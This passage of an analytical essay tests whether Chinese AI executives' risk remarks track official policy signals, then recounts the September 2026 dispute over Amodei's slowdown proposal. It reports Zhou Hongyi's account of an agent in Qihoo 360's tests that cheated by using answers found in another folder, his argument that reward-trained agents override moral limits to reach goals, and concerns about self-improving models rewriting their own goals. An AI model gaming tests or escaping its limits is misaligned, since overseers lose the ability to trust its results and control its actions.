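| March 2024 | Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian and Edward Tian (four signatures) | No |
| June 2024 | Wang Xiaochuan | No |
| September 2024 | Tang Jie | Yes |
| November 2024 | Ant Group executive | No |
| July 2025 | Zhu Yibo and Tian Tian (two signatures) | Yes |
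| 22 October 2025 | Zhang Peng | Yes |
| 7 November 2025 | Chen Deli | No |

Four of the eleven are inside, and chance predicts 3.6. Changing the length of the windows or removing Zhipu makes little difference:

| Window | Share of the three years | Inside, all 11 remarks | Expected by chance | Inside, without Zhipu (8 remarks) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 22% | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
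| 90 days | 33% | 4 | 3.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 180 days | 56% | 6 | 6.1 | 4 | 4.5 |

(The 180-day windows overlap in 2025, and each day counts once.)

A looser definition of risk talk doesn't show a link to the signals either. Six more remarks touched on safety without naming a harm, including Robin Li's call for "risk prevention" in June 2023 and Zhou Hongyi's comment on hallucinations in August 2024. When these are included, 6 of the 17 remarks fall inside the 90-day windows, compared with 5.6 expected by chance.

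Even the four hits are weak evidence. Zhang signed on or shortly before day 88 of a 90-day window. Zhu and Tian signed in the days before 26 July 2025, and the window after the Politburo session closed on 24 July. If they signed on the 25th, their signatures fall in a one-day gap between two windows, and only two hits remain. An executive responding to a signal would more naturally speak in the first few weeks of a window than in the last few days.

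Including more signals would make the result look stronger. With a window after each of the fourteen signals from 2023 to 2025, the windows would cover roughly 70% of the period and include ten of the eleven remarks, compared with about eight expected by chance. But four of those ten are the March 2024 signatures, which would then count as a response to TC260's rules for testing chatbots.

Using these windows also assumes that a signal's effect wears off, but a Party decision might permanently make executives freer to discuss a subject. Five of the eleven remarks came before the Third Plenum text and six after it, in periods of similar length. If each event is counted once, however many people signed, there were two before the text and five after. This is the most favourable result for the hypothesis, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in five.

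### What the count cannot settle

Eleven remarks are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. At least seven would have to fall inside the 90-day windows for the probability of a chance result to drop below 5%. Even if a signal doubled the rate at which executives talked about risk, the test would fail to detect the effect about three times out of four. The test also assumes that the remarks are independent, which they are not, since four people signed the same statement in March 2024 and two signed another in July 2025.

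The timing of the signals also makes their effect hard to isolate. Every day but one between late April and late October 2025 falls within a window, so almost any remark from those six months counts as following a signal. Three of the four signals came in July, when the World AI Conference brings executives, scientists and foreigners to Shanghai anyway. Chinese models also became much stronger over the three years, which could have made later remarks more frequent even without the signals.

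Missing sources could bias the result in either direction. Much of the known record comes from English-language newsletters, translations and foreign news agencies, whose editors are more likely to notice a founder who mentions extinction than one who mentions fraud. They also paid far more attention to Chinese AI after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, so part of any later increase in risk language may come from better coverage. Some remarks have no exact date. Zhang's speech on aligning superintelligence, for example, is known only to be from 2024.

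Silence is even harder to account for, because an executive who reads a new document and decides to say nothing leaves no record. If one founder felt freer to speak about risk after a signal and another became more careful, the total number of remarks would stay the same even though both had responded.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

Chinese officials took two actions within two days in September 2026 that can serve as a check from outside the 2023–2025 period. They rejected an American call to slow AI down and published new guidance that warned about self-improving AI.

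On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that leading laboratories had to improve their models more slowly. Musk agreed within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China and preserve its lead, while bringing China under similar limits on the pace of development.

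China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked whether a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also presents his reply as a response to the proposed curbs on China. TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework the same day.

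These positions are compatible, because a government can worry about self-improving AI and still refuse a plan meant to keep its country behind. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The sensible conclusion for a Chinese executive was that he could talk about AI getting out of control but should stay away from the American plan.

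State media mostly did not include comments from company leaders. For its long article on 18 September, the Global Times interviewed analysts and academics, who argued that Anthropic wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. They also noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports of Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale.

One company, Zhou Hongyi's Qihoo 360, did respond on 14 September, the day two ministries condemned the essay. Securities Times' *三六零回应全球AI大厂呼吁"限速"* (2026) reported its statement, which treated the proposed slowdown as a useful opportunity. Qihoo 360 said that a speed limit would allow time for safety work but would not remove the danger, and that independent specialists should attack and test models because developers cannot be trusted to check their own. The company's own business is close to the independent testing it asked for.

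Zhou went much further a month later in a long interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026). He called loss of control certain, using the word 失控, and said the only question was how much harm it would do. His argument doesn't require machines to be conscious:

1. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks.
2. This gives the models a tendency to reach a goal by any means available.
3. When the goal is strong enough, the moral limits that developers have added stop working.
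4. An agent that takes ten steps towards its goal may take one that conflicts with human interests.

He said that in his company's own tests, an agent that found the answers stored in another folder would use them to cheat. He thought an out-of-control agent would probably not cause a disaster today, but he compared the future risk to keeping a tiger instead of a mouse.

Zhou also repeated the official suspicion of American motives. He accused American companies of shouting "brake" while pressing the accelerator, exaggerating incidents to prove that they had reached AGI, and hoping that regulation would shut out latecomers. But he thought people in China who dismissed AI safety as an American trick were being one-sided, and he insisted that loss of control was "not a lie".

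Zhou's October interview fits the hypothesis better than anything else in the record. Xi had used the word 失控 (loss of control) in July, and in September TC260 had described models breaking rules to finish a task. Zhou, a well-known company head, then said much the same in Chinese to a domestic audience. But there are good reasons to doubt that the official signals prompted him. He based his case on American incidents and his own company's tests, and he used the interview to describe Qihoo 360's AI defence systems. He had also already said, in a remark the company quoted on 14 September, that more capable AI would do more damage if it got out of control, so Version 3.0 is unlikely to have given him the idea.

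Zhipu, by contrast, announced on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, that it was raising about $5 billion. Around 60% would go towards its next models, the computing power for them and a "complete self-training" system, in which each generation of its GLM model trains in an environment that the previous one built. Yicai's *港股大模型双雄大跌，新融资与海外巨头"减速"信号冲击* (2026) described the system as a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, in which the models also produce their own data and improve their own infrastructure. Tang Jie told a results meeting that the main difficulty was whether a model could judge for itself when to stop training and when to correct its mistakes. Safety researchers would recognise this problem, but Tang didn't say what might happen if the model judged wrongly.

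Tang had written an internal letter about these ambitions on 11 July, between two speeches in which Xi warned about AI. Its recurring themes included safety governance, self-evolving AI and AGI. *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), a commentary republished by 虎嗅网, attributed the letter to concern about Zhipu's share price. According to the commentary, investors had just started to value MiniMax like an ordinary software business, and Tang wanted them to see Zhipu as an AGI company before they valued it the same way.

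Investors gave executives another reason to avoid the slowdown. On 14 September Zhipu's shares fell by more than 10% at one point and MiniMax's by more than 6%, which Yicai attributed to both Zhipu's share sale and the American announcements. No chief executive of a leading Chinese model developer is known to have supported Amodei's call. That includes Zhang Peng, who eleven months earlier had signed a statement asking for something more drastic, a ban on superintelligence. That statement, however, did not come with a plan to keep chips from China.

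Scientists and advisers again did most of the public arguing about the slowdown. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Kanchwala reported in early December that Gao Wen had told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, runs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but also called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

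Gao did accept restrictions on one kind of AI, systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In January Tang had said he hoped a machine would one day define its own training tasks and rewards, so a regulator who followed Gao's advice might question Zhipu about that aim.
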